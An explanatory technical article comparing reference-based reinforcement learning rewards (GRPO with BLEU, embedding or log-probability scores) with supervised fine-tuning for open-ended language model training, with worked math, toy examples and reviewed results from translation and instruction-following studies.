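# Reference-based rewards for open-ended reinforcement learning of language models: reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning in disguise?

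## What a reference-based reward is

A reference-based reward is a score for how close a language model's answer comes to a reference answer for the same prompt. A person or a stronger model writes the reference answer, and training treats it as a good response. Researchers use these scores in reinforcement learning, a family of training methods that score the text a model produces and make high-scoring kinds of text more likely. Since 2025, several groups have applied reference-based rewards to open-ended tasks such as advice, explanation and creative writing, where no program can check whether an answer is right. Some report results as good as those from a reward model, a separate network trained on human judgments to score answers.

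An older and simpler use of reference answers is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce them token by token. Anyone who has the references for a reference-based reward could have run SFT on them instead, so for each of these experiments it matters whether reinforcement learning added anything that SFT would not have.

### The model as a policy, and the SFT loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the response so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy is the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses. It is usually written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$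 denotes the model's adjustable parameters.

SFT takes a prompt $x$ and its reference answer $y^*$, which has $T$ tokens, and adjusts the parameters to lower this loss:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

Each term depends on the probability the model gives to one reference token, given the prompt and the reference tokens before it. A token adds about 2.3 to the sum if its probability is 0.1, and about 0.7 if its probability is 0.5. Training therefore pushes up the probability of every reference token, whether important or incidental. The model doesn't generate any text during SFT, and the loss doesn't take into account responses that express the same content in other words.

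### Reinforcement learning and one step of GRPO

In reinforcement learning, the training program gives the model, called the policy, a prompt and samples a response one token at a time according to the policy's probabilities. Each sampled response is called a rollout, and the same prompt can yield different rollouts because sampling is random. A reward function then gives each rollout a number. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the update takes the direction in which the parameters must move to make the sampled text more likely and multiplies it by a number for how good that text was, so the text becomes more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. This kind of learning is on-policy, meaning that the text comes from the current model.

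*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from DeepSeek, introduced a widely used algorithm for this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), normally needs a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO replaces that network's estimate with the average reward of several rollouts sampled for the same prompt.

Suppose the prompt asks how to keep basil alive indoors, and the reference answer recommends keeping it in a sunny window, watering it when the soil is dry, and pinching off the flowers. The policy produces four rollouts, and each gets a score for its similarity to the reference. The numbers here are invented.

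| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the history of basil in cooking | 0.10 | −0.20 | −1.07 |
| B: general remarks on houseplants | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.53 |
| C: light and water | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| D: light, water and pinching off flowers | 0.60 | +0.30 | +1.60 |

The average reward is 0.30 and the standard deviation is about 0.187. GRPO subtracts the average, $\bar r$, from each reward $r_i$ and divides by the standard deviation, $s$:

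$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},\qquad \bar r=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j$$

The result $A_i$ is the rollout's advantage, its reward relative to the rest of its group, and $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group (64 per question in DeepSeek's own run). Every token of a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update therefore makes all of D's tokens more likely, including any clumsy opening sentence, and makes the tokens of A and B less likely. C's reward pushes its tokens in neither direction. To limit the change, GRPO stops pushing a token once its probability has moved a set distance in the intended direction, and it penalizes drift away from a frozen earlier version of the model. (The literature calls that version the "reference model", which is unrelated to reference answers.) The program then samples new rollouts from the changed policy and repeats the procedure.

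Only differences between rewards within a group affect the advantages. Adding 0.3 to all four rewards would leave the advantages unchanged, and four equal rewards would give no signal. So a similarity score can work even if it is a poor absolute measure of quality, as long as it tends to score the better rollouts for a prompt above the worse ones.

Dividing by the standard deviation is less helpful. Rewards of 0.28, 0.29, 0.30 and 0.33 produce exactly the advantages in the table, although the four rollouts would be nearly equal in similarity. With a graded score, small differences in wording could therefore produce full-sized updates. Lambert discusses the corresponding bias for right-or-wrong rewards, which gives more weight to prompts whose rollouts are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, and describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. However, this variant gives less weight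 to hard prompts on which only one or two rollouts succeed.

### Why answer checkers and reward models fit open-ended text poorly

When answers are either right or wrong, a program can supply the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models, named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR keeps the earlier training objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) similarly defines it as training on automatically checkable signals rather than models of human preference. RLVR is used mainly for mathematics and code, because a program can check a final number or run software tests.

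This method is already hard to apply to many exam questions. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the multi-subject questions they analyzed had a single numerical answer that a rule could verify. The reference answers in their mathematics test set averaged between 34 and 54 words, depending on school level, compared with one word in GSM8K and 1.3 words in MATH, two standard test sets. They turned to a second language model to decide whether a response matched the reference. A request for a wedding speech, unlike these exam questions, has no correct answer, and two excellent speeches may share almost no phrases.

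A trained reward model can score any response to any prompt without comparing it to a correct reference answer. In the standard recipe Lambert describes, people choose between two responses to a prompt, and a network learns to give each response a single score, with higher scores for the responses people chose. The first response's score minus the second's gives the predicted probability that a person would choose the first. Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%.

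The difficulty is getting good preference data. Lambert estimates that making good use of human preference data costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and that a smaller contract with a data vendor is about $500,000. The comparisons work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a team cannot reuse old data forever. People's choices are also biased, for example toward long answers, certain formatting and flattery, and the trained model can learn these biases. Many teams avoid the expense by using a ready-made reward model or collecting judgments from another language model. The cost argument is therefore strongest for a team that would have to build its own reward model.

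References can be far cheaper. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which used word overlap as the reward for instruction following, collected answers to 50,000 prompts from several commercial models for about $352. The price was low partly because other companies had already paid to train those models. Chang and colleagues point out that references can cost more than preference judgments when people must write them for complex tasks.

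### Three kinds of similarity score

An overlap reward counts words or phrases that the rollout shares with the reference. The best-known example is BLEU, originally a metric for evaluating machine translation. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) presents a related method that uses a language model to extract elements of content and style from the reference beforehand, then checks each rollout against them by rule.

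An embedding reward loosely compares the meanings of the rollout and the reference. A neural network turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers), and the reward is high when the two vectors are close together. A paraphrase can score well even if it shares few words with the reference.

The remaining kind of reward is based on the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer. The policy first writes a chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes an answer, and the training program then computes the probability of the reference answer given that reasoning. The reward is either this probability (a probability reward) or its logarithm (a log-probability reward). SFT maximizes the same logarithm, so the log-probability reward is the one most naturally suspected of being SFT in disguise.

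### What a comparison has to show

SFT takes much more information from a reference than reinforcement learning does. SFT uses every token of the reference as a target. With an overlap or embedding reward, GRPO uses the reference only to compute one number per rollout, and never trains the model on the reference's text. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, lists as unresolved the more general questions of when yes-or-no rewards are enough, when training needs richer labels, and how to combine the two. The experiments on open-ended text already have the richer labels, so it seems odd at first to discard most of the information in them.

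There is still reason to expect a benefit from reinforcement learning. In experiments on a small mathematics model, *DeepSeekMath* compared two ways of fine-tuning on sampled solutions that reached the correct answer. One method sampled from the model as it was before training, and the other sampled from the current model throughout training. They performed about equally well early on, but sampling from the current model was clearly better later. GRPO, which also makes poor responses less likely, did better still. These gains depended on rewards derived from answer correctness, and a similarity score is a weaker guide.

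*DeepSeekMath* also reports that reinforcement learning raised the share of problems on which the most common answer among many samples was right, but not the share on which at least one sample was right. Training seemed to make good answers more frequent without making new ones possible. If the same held for open-ended text, GRPO would mostly select among responses the model could already write, whereas SFT could bring in material from a better writer.

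Open-ended text has no answer key at test time either, so researchers usually evaluate it with an LLM judge, a language model that reads a prompt with one or more responses and gives a verdict or a score. Lambert names MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and WildBench among the evaluations of this type, and reproduces a judge's instructions, which include a warning against favoring a response for its length or position. Despite such warnings, a small lead in a judge's scores may still come from formatting or length, so it is very useful to have human readers check the results.

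Once a measure is chosen, three comparisons are useful. The first is with the model before this round of training, which shows whether the training helped. SFT on good references often helps too, so an improvement over that earlier model does not identify the cause.

The comparison with reward-model training keeps the algorithm the same and changes the source of the reward. If the results are equal, a similarity score can replace a reward model, which may save money. But equal results do not show that the gains came from reinforcement learning, because the references may have contained enough information for SFT to reach the same level.

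Only a comparison with SFT on the same references addresses that possibility. A fair comparison needs a matched SFT baseline, which uses the same prompts and references and a comparable training budget. Budgets are hard to equate because, in one pass over the data, a GRPO run with eight rollouts per prompt processes about eight times as many responses as SFT and must also generate them. Matching the number of passes, the number of updates or the total compute can each give a different SFT baseline.

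Su and colleagues' results on exam questions show how much the apparent gain from reinforcement learning can depend on the baseline. On the multi-subject questions, the untrained model got 15.0% right. Reinforcement learning with a simple rule, which checked whether the reference answer appeared in the response, raised this to 24.2%, but SFT on the reference answers reached 23.1%, nearly all of the same gain. The gap was much larger in mathematics, where the untrained model got 43.4%, SFT 45.7% and reinforcement learning 57.2%. Replacing the rule with a graded word-overlap score lowered the mathematics result to 41.7%, below the untrained model. The SFT runs used bare reference answers with no chain of thought, while the reinforcement learning runs used full responses, so part of the large gap in mathematics may come from being able to reason before answering.

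## When rewarding similarity amounts to supervised fine-tuning

SFT and reinforcement learning both update the model by the gradient of some text's log-probability, multiplied by a number. The gradient is the direction that makes the text more likely. In SFT, the text is the reference answer and the number is always 1. In policy gradient methods, which include GRPO, the text is a rollout and the number depends on its reward. For one particular reward, the two updates are equal on average.

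### SFT as a policy gradient

Suppose a rollout earns a reward of 1 if it matches the reference answer token for token, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the training program divides this reward by the probability that the policy gave to the rollout. The average update over all possible rollouts $y$ is then

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$$

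The symbol $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ stands for the exact-match reward. The leading factor is the chance of sampling $y$, and it cancels the division. Every term except the reference's is zero, and what remains is the SFT update, apart from the factor $1/T$ that averages over tokens. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derive this identity and call it a "theoretical lens", since nobody would run SFT by waiting for exact matches. (If the reward is itself a probability computed by the policy, the gradient has a further term, which belongs with those rewards.)

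*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) points out two limits of this view. First, the two objectives have the same gradient but need not have the same value. Second, when the identity is applied token by token, the preceding tokens still come from the reference, so SFT never trains the model to continue from tokens it chose itself.

Without the division by probability, the average update for an exact-match reward is $\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$ times the SFT update. For a single prompt, this changes only the size of the update, not its direction. Over a whole dataset, however, SFT strongly reinforces every reference, while exact-match reinforcement learning mostly reinforces those that are already likely under the model.

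Wu and colleagues argue that SFT tends to generalize worse than reinforcement learning because this division produces very large updates for unlikely references. Their alternative, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on 100,000 worked solutions. Its average score on five benchmarks was 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary SFT and 31.6% after DFT.

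The change can also do harm. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions. SFT raised its average accuracy from 31.4% to 33.4%, and DFT lowered it to 29.2%. An unlikely token may be an arbitrary choice of words, which the model can safely ignore, or a fact that the model lacks. DFT gives both a small weight. When they added a penalty for drifting away from the original model, accuracy reached 42.0%. None of these methods samples a rollout, so a better-designed form of SFT can achieve some of the gains that people associate with reinforcement learning.

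Zhu and colleagues also relate the two objectives through the inequality $u \geq 1+\log u$. In the simplest case, the expected exact-match reward is $\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$, which is at least $1+\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$. SFT raises this lower bound. The bound is nearly exact when the reference has probability 0.9, where it equals 0.895. At probability 0.01 it is about −3.6, which is uninformative because the reward is never negative.

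### Four possible responses

Unlike an exact-match reward, a similarity reward gives partial credit. In the example below, a model can produce only four responses to a prompt, and the probabilities and rewards are invented. Each response has a raw score called a logit. The model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The last two columns show the direction each method pushes the logits at the first step.

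| Response | Probability | Reward | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.01 | 1.0 | +0.007 | +0.99 |
| Paraphrase | 0.19 | 0.6 | +0.064 | −0.19 |
| Partly right | 0.30 | 0.3 | +0.011 | −0.30 |
| Off-topic | 0.50 | 0.1 | −0.082 | −0.50 |

The expected reward is $0.01\times1+0.19\times0.6+0.30\times0.3+0.50\times0.1=0.264$. The policy gradient for each logit is the response's probability times its reward minus the expected reward, so for the paraphrase it is $0.19\times(0.6-0.264)\approx0.064$. SFT follows the gradient of the reference's log-probability, which is $1-p$ for the reference's logit and $-p$ for every other logit, where $p$ is the probability of the response in question.

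So SFT lowers the paraphrase's logit. It lowers the off-topic response's logit more, but only because the off-topic response was more likely to begin with, and the quality of the paraphrase has no effect. Reinforcement learning raises the paraphrase's logit about nine times as fast as the reference's, because the model produces the paraphrase far more often than the reference.

Even so, if nothing constrains the policy, both methods move the reference's probability toward 1. That maximizes expected reward, because the reference has the highest reward, and it also minimizes the SFT loss. If the four logits are free parameters and each update has the size shown in the table, SFT brings the reference above 0.9 after 11 updates. (The paraphrase's probability rises slightly for the first two, because the off-topic response falls faster, and then declines.) Under reinforcement learning, however,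 the paraphrase passes 0.9 after about 40 updates, while the reference falls to about half of its initial probability. The reference then takes thousands of updates to overtake the paraphrase, so a training run of ordinary length would end with the paraphrase still the most probable response.

That calculation uses exact averages, but GRPO estimates them from samples. A group of eight rollouts has a chance of $1-0.99^8$, or about 7.7%, of containing the reference at least once, and an 81% chance of containing the paraphrase. Real references have probabilities much lower than 0.01. If a reference has 100 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about 0.00003, and about one group in 4,700 would contain it. With a probability of 0.5 per token, the model would in practice never produce it. GRPO with an exact-match reward would then learn nothing,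 because all the rewards in a group would be zero. A graded reward still separates better rollouts from worse ones, but it reinforces text that the model already writes.

One remedy is to put the reference into the group deliberately. *GFT* (Gan, Pan et al., 2026) built groups of eight from one expert solution, three solutions by a stronger model and four rollouts, and computed advantages across the whole group. On the MATH benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 60.7% after SFT, 66.0% after GRPO and 70.5% after this mixed training. But DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct scored lower after mixed training (44.8%) than after SFT (46.5%). The SFT runs used 100,000 examples, while the others used 10,000 prompts with eight responses each, so the number of responses was roughly comparable but the variety of prompts was not.

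### The effect of a penalty for drift

GRPO's penalty for drift away from the starting policy, $\pi_0$, uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are equal, and swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value. Training then maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a short derivation of the best policy. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each response's probability must be zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1:

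$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Here $\lambda$ is a constant that enforces the sum. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is the starting policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. For the four responses it looks like this:

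| | Reference | Paraphrase | Partly right | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| $\beta=1$ | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| $\beta=0.2$ | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| $\beta=0.05$ | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With a weak penalty, the target is close to SFT's. But with $\beta=0.2$, the paraphrase remains the most likely response no matter how long training runs. The reference overtakes the paraphrase only when its reward lead of 0.4, divided by $\beta$, exceeds the logarithm of the paraphrase's initial 19-to-1 lead in probability, which requires $\beta$ below about 0.14.

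The condition is far stricter for long text. Suppose a reference has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, and all the acceptable paraphrases together have probability 0.19 and a reward of 0.6. The reference would become more probable than the paraphrases only if $\beta$ were below about 0.006. A similarity reward therefore amounts to SFT in its final result only if training lasts long enough and either the penalty is very weak or the reward falls off very steeply around the reference.

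### Forward and reverse KL

Reinforcement learning and SFT also approach their targets from opposite sides. Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ into the penalized objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Since $Z$ doesn't depend on the policy being trained, maximizing the left side means minimizing $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) proves this equivalence, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses it to compare training methods. This divergence, called the reverse KL, is an average over the policy's own rollouts because the policy is the first argument.

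SFT minimizes the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which averages over text drawn from the target distribution $p$. If the target puts all its probability on the reference $y^*$, this average has a single term, $-\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$, which is the SFT loss for the whole response.

The direction of the KL divergence affects the optimum only if the policy can't match the target exactly. Suppose the target gives probability 0.5 to each of two good answers, and a policy always gives one of them. The reverse KL is only $\log 2$, or about 0.69, but the forward KL is infinite because the policy never produces the other answer. A loss of variety can therefore raise the forward KL far more than the reverse KL.

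According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this becomes a practical problem when $\beta$ is small and the model can't represent the target exactly. Training then tends toward policies that concentrate on a few valid outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the expected-reward objective itself, which the KL penalty merely opposes. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome.

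Wu and colleagues regard this same division as SFT's main defect, but the two positions are compatible. If the training program divides a graded reward by the rollout's probability and treats the result as a constant, the sampling probability cancels as before, and the average update becomes $\sum_y r(y)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. This is SFT on every possible response, weighted by reward. For the four responses, it leads to probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, in proportion to the rewards. With an exact-match reward, the same division leaves a single target, and so no variety.

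SFT can have the same target as penalized reinforcement learning. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) shows that SFT on weighted samples fits a policy proportional to the sampling probability times the weight. If the samples come from $\pi_0$ and the weight is $\exp(r/\beta)$, that policy is $\pi^*$. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that when rewards are 0 or 1, SFT on the current model's successful outputs takes the same step as REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm, up to a positive scaling factor. Both cases use the SFT loss function and differ from ordinary SFT in where the text comes from and how much weight each text gets.

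### Partial credit without reinforcement learning

Google researchers tested one such method long before the current experiments. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, replaced the single reference with a cloud of texts around it:

$$q(y\mid y^*;\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y,y^*)}{\tau}\right)$$

Reward-augmented maximum likelihood (RAML) draws a text from this distribution and takes an ordinary SFT step on it, which minimizes the forward KL from $q$ to the policy. The temperature $\tau$ controls how widely $q$ spreads around the reference. As $\tau$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the reference and RAML becomes SFT.

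This target has the same exponential form as $\pi^*$ but no factor for the starting policy. Among the four responses, $q$ with $\tau=0.2$ assigns probability 0.85 to the reference and 0.12 to the paraphrase, whereas $\pi^*$ with $\beta=0.2$ assigns them 0.20 and 0.51. Norouzi and colleagues compare RAML with reinforcement learning that has a bonus for randomness instead of a penalty for drift. Those two objectives share the optimum $q$ but minimize KL divergence in opposite directions. *Softmax Q-Distribution Estimation for Structured Prediction* (2017) later describes the choice of $q$ as heuristic and proposes a replacement with better theoretical properties.

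In the experiments the reward was the negative of the edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn a text into the reference. On TIMIT, a speech recognition test in which the model outputs a sequence of basic speech sounds, the error rate fell from 22.2% with ordinary training to 19.9% with $\tau=0.9$. At that temperature nearly every training target of 20 sounds contained errors, often five to nine. On English-to-French translation the average BLEU score rose from 36.5 to 36.9 with $\tau=0.85$. Higher temperatures reduced the gains on both tasks.

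These results show that partial credit can improve on plain SFT without any rollouts from the model. However, the altered targets contained random substitutions rather than sensible paraphrases, so part of the benefit may have come from discouraging overconfidence. Norouzi and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch, and a large pretrained model may benefit less.

RAML is also limited in practice because it needs samples from $q$. These are easy to produce for edit distance, since a program can make random edits, but there is no comparably simple way to generate texts in proportion to their exponentiated reward when the reward is embedding similarity. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by sampling from the policy and scoring the results.

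### SFT as inverse reinforcement learning

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) gives another proof, showing that SFT is a special case of inverse soft-Q learning. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function under which an expert's observed behavior, here the reference answers, would be the best choice.

In their setting, a state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and an action $a_t$ is the next token. A function $Q(s,a)$ assigns a value to each possible token, and $V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$ summarizes the value of the state. The policy satisfies $\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, so a language model's logits can serve as $Q$. For an expert response of $H$ tokens, inverse soft-Q learning maximizes

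$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big]-V(s_0)$$

Replacing $Q(s_t,a_t)$ with $\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+V(s_t)$ turns the sum into the log-probabilities of the tokens plus the differences $V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1})$. The intermediate values cancel, the initial value cancels with the last term, and the final value is zero by definition. This leaves $\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$, which SFT maximizes. The proof assumes that later rewards count as much as earlier ones and that the method adds no restriction to the reward.

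A trained SFT model therefore contains an implicit reward for every token, equal to the token's log-probability up to terms that cancel over the response. But training the model on the reward $\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ with an entropy bonus of weight 1 would change nothing, because the SFT policy is already optimal. With little or no bonus, the reward favors short responses, because each additional token adds a log-probability that is zero or negative.

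Li, Vu and colleagues therefore subtracted the log-probability under $\pi_{\text{half}}$, a copy of the model saved halfway through SFT. The resulting reward, $\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}-\log\pi_{\text{half}}$, is positive for tokens that became more likely in the second half of training. If a KL penalty keeps the policy near the SFT model, the formula for $\pi^*$ gives an optimum proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}\,(\pi_{\text{SFT}}/\pi_{\text{half}})^{1/\beta}$. Reinforcement learning with this reward continues the change SFT began and applies it to the model's own rollouts.

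They tried this on four pretrained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using the same 100,000 prompts for SFT and reinforcement learning. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the models trained with reinforcement learning to the SFT models in 55% to 67% of comparisons, depending on the model and the set of prompts. When the researchers left out the halfway copy and rewarded $\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ alone, the win rate fell below 50% in 11 of 12 cases.

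This is evidence that reinforcement learning can get more out of a set of references than one SFT run did, even though the reward came entirely from SFT. But the reinforced models also received extra training, and the baselines did not include a longer or better-tuned SFT run. The theorem alone also cannot explain the gain, because the plain log-probability reward failed and the gain depended on the comparison with an earlier copy.

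### The dispute in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation faced the same question years earlier. They trained systems on reference translations with SFT, then continued with reinforcement learning, using BLEU against references as the reward. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) reported a record result on a Chinese–English task with a system that combined reinforcement learning with extra single-language text.

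Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, doubted that the reward caused such gains. In their German–English experiment, training with a BLEU reward raised the BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every output a reward of 1, the score rose to 30.72.

A constant reward should leave the model unchanged on average. But when training uses one sample at a time, each update makes the sampled token more likely, and most sampled tokens were already likely. Choshen and colleagues argued that this sharpens the distribution, which they called the peakiness effect, and that sharper distributions can improve BLEU regardless of the reward. When they trained with BLEU as the reward, the average entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are, fell from 3.45 to 2.82.

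They also simulated how long a correct token takes to become the most likely one. With a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, it did so within 100,000 steps only if it started in second place. In the real translation system, the correct token started outside the top three in about half of the contexts where the system's first choice was wrong. This agrees with the four-response example, where the reference gains little because the model rarely samples it.

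Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that the earlier experiment had left little to learn. When they continued training on the same kind of text, reinforcement learning gained at most about 0.5 BLEU. They then took a system trained on one collection of texts and adapted it to another, the transcribed talks of IWSLT14, with these results:

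| Training on the new texts | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, one sample | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus a running average | 24.53 |
| BLEU reward, five samples compared with each other | 27.08 |
| SFT on the reference translations | 29.38 |

The constant reward sharpened the distribution more than any other variant but brought no improvement, so peakiness cannot explain the improvements from other rewards. Rewards that could lower an output's probability as well as raise it worked much better than rewards that could only raise it. GRPO can also do both, and it assigns zero advantage when all rewards in a group are equal, so a constant reward cannot sharpen the distribution. However, GRPO still has difficulty reinforcing text that the model rarely samples.

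A higher BLEU score also does not guarantee a better translation. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) cites an earlier system for which reinforcement learning raised BLEU but did not improve results in human evaluation.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer showed that the reward matters, but their results favor SFT whenever the references are available for training. They included SFT only for comparison, because they wanted to simulate learning from human ratings where no reference translation exists. Their best reinforcement learning method gained 6.7 BLEU points from the new references, while SFT gained 9.0, even though BLEU was also the reinforcement learning reward.

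## BLEU as the reward for instruction following

BLEU was a natural reward for translation systems because good translations of the same sentence usually share many words. Good answers to the same chatbot request may share very few, and researchers have long considered BLEU a poor measure of such answers. Chang and colleagues nonetheless used BLEU as the only reward in BLEUBERI, a GRPO method they posted in May 2025 and presented at NeurIPS later that year. Their main finding is that BLEUBERI comes close to GRPO with a reward model. They also compared BLEUBERI with SFT on the same references, and the result depends heavily on how long SFT runs.

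### How BLEU scores a response

An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ consecutive words. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in the reference. BLEU multiplies the geometric mean of the four precisions by a brevity penalty, BP:

$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\cdot\exp\!\left(\frac14\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\right),\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ \exp(1-r/c) & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}$$

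Here $c$ is the length of the response and $r$ is the length of the reference. Suppose the reference is "Water the basil when the soil feels dry to the touch" and the response is "Water the basil when the soil is dry".

| $n$ | N-grams in the response | Also in the reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.600 |

The product of the precisions is 0.25, and its fourth root is about 0.71. The response has 8 words and the reference 11, so the brevity penalty is $\exp(1-11/8)\approx0.69$, and the BLEU score is about 0.49. "Give it a drink once its earth has dried out" gives much the same advice but shares no words with the reference, so it scores zero.

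A repeated n-gram earns credit only as often as it occurs in the reference, so a response can't score well by repeating "the". The brevity penalty doesn't apply to long responses, but their extra words lower the precisions unless they match the reference. With several references, each n-gram gets credit up to its highest count in any one of them. Chang and colleagues also smooth the precisions, so that a response with no matching four-word sequence doesn't automatically score zero.

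### Agreement with human preferences

Before training any model, Chang and colleagues checked whether BLEU gives higher scores to the responses that people prefer. They used records from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models and choose the better one. They sampled 900 comparisons without ties and collected reference answers from nine language models. Some models refused to answer certain prompts, which left 889 comparisons. For each pair, they counted the response with the higher BLEU score as the metric's choice.

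With five references per prompt, BLEU agreed with the human choice 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for a rule that always picks the longer response and 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters. The figure for a reward model with 27 billion parameters is uncertain, because the latest version of the paper, which Chang and colleagues posted in October 2025, still gives 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% in the results. BLEU trails that model by either 1.4 or 3.4 points. With this many pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so BLEU is close to both reward models whichever figure is correct.

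The references had to be good. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave more than 72% agreement, but references from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, gave 60.9%, which is worse than always picking the longer response. References also worked less well when their length was very different from that of the responses. Those from Gemini 2.5 Pro were about 4.5 times as long as the responses and gave 69.5%.

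One prompt asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. One response gave 6.1 billion, as the reference did, and scored 0.18. The other gave wrong figures and scored 0.10. Word matching can thus capture facts and format, at least when a fact has one usual wording. In a larger set of 18,219 comparisons, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code, but did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where equivalent answers can look quite different.

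The two responses in each of these pairs came from different models, which may differ a lot in ability. GRPO compares several responses from one model to the same prompt, so the reward has to make finer distinctions.

### The training runs

The training prompts came from the SFT data for Tulu 3, which already includes a reference answer for each prompt. Chang and colleagues selected 50,000 prompts, most of them writing tasks. People wrote 45.2% of the references for these prompts, and models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. The untrained model answered all 50,000, and the researchers kept the 5,000 "hard prompts" on which its answers had the lowest BLEU scores.

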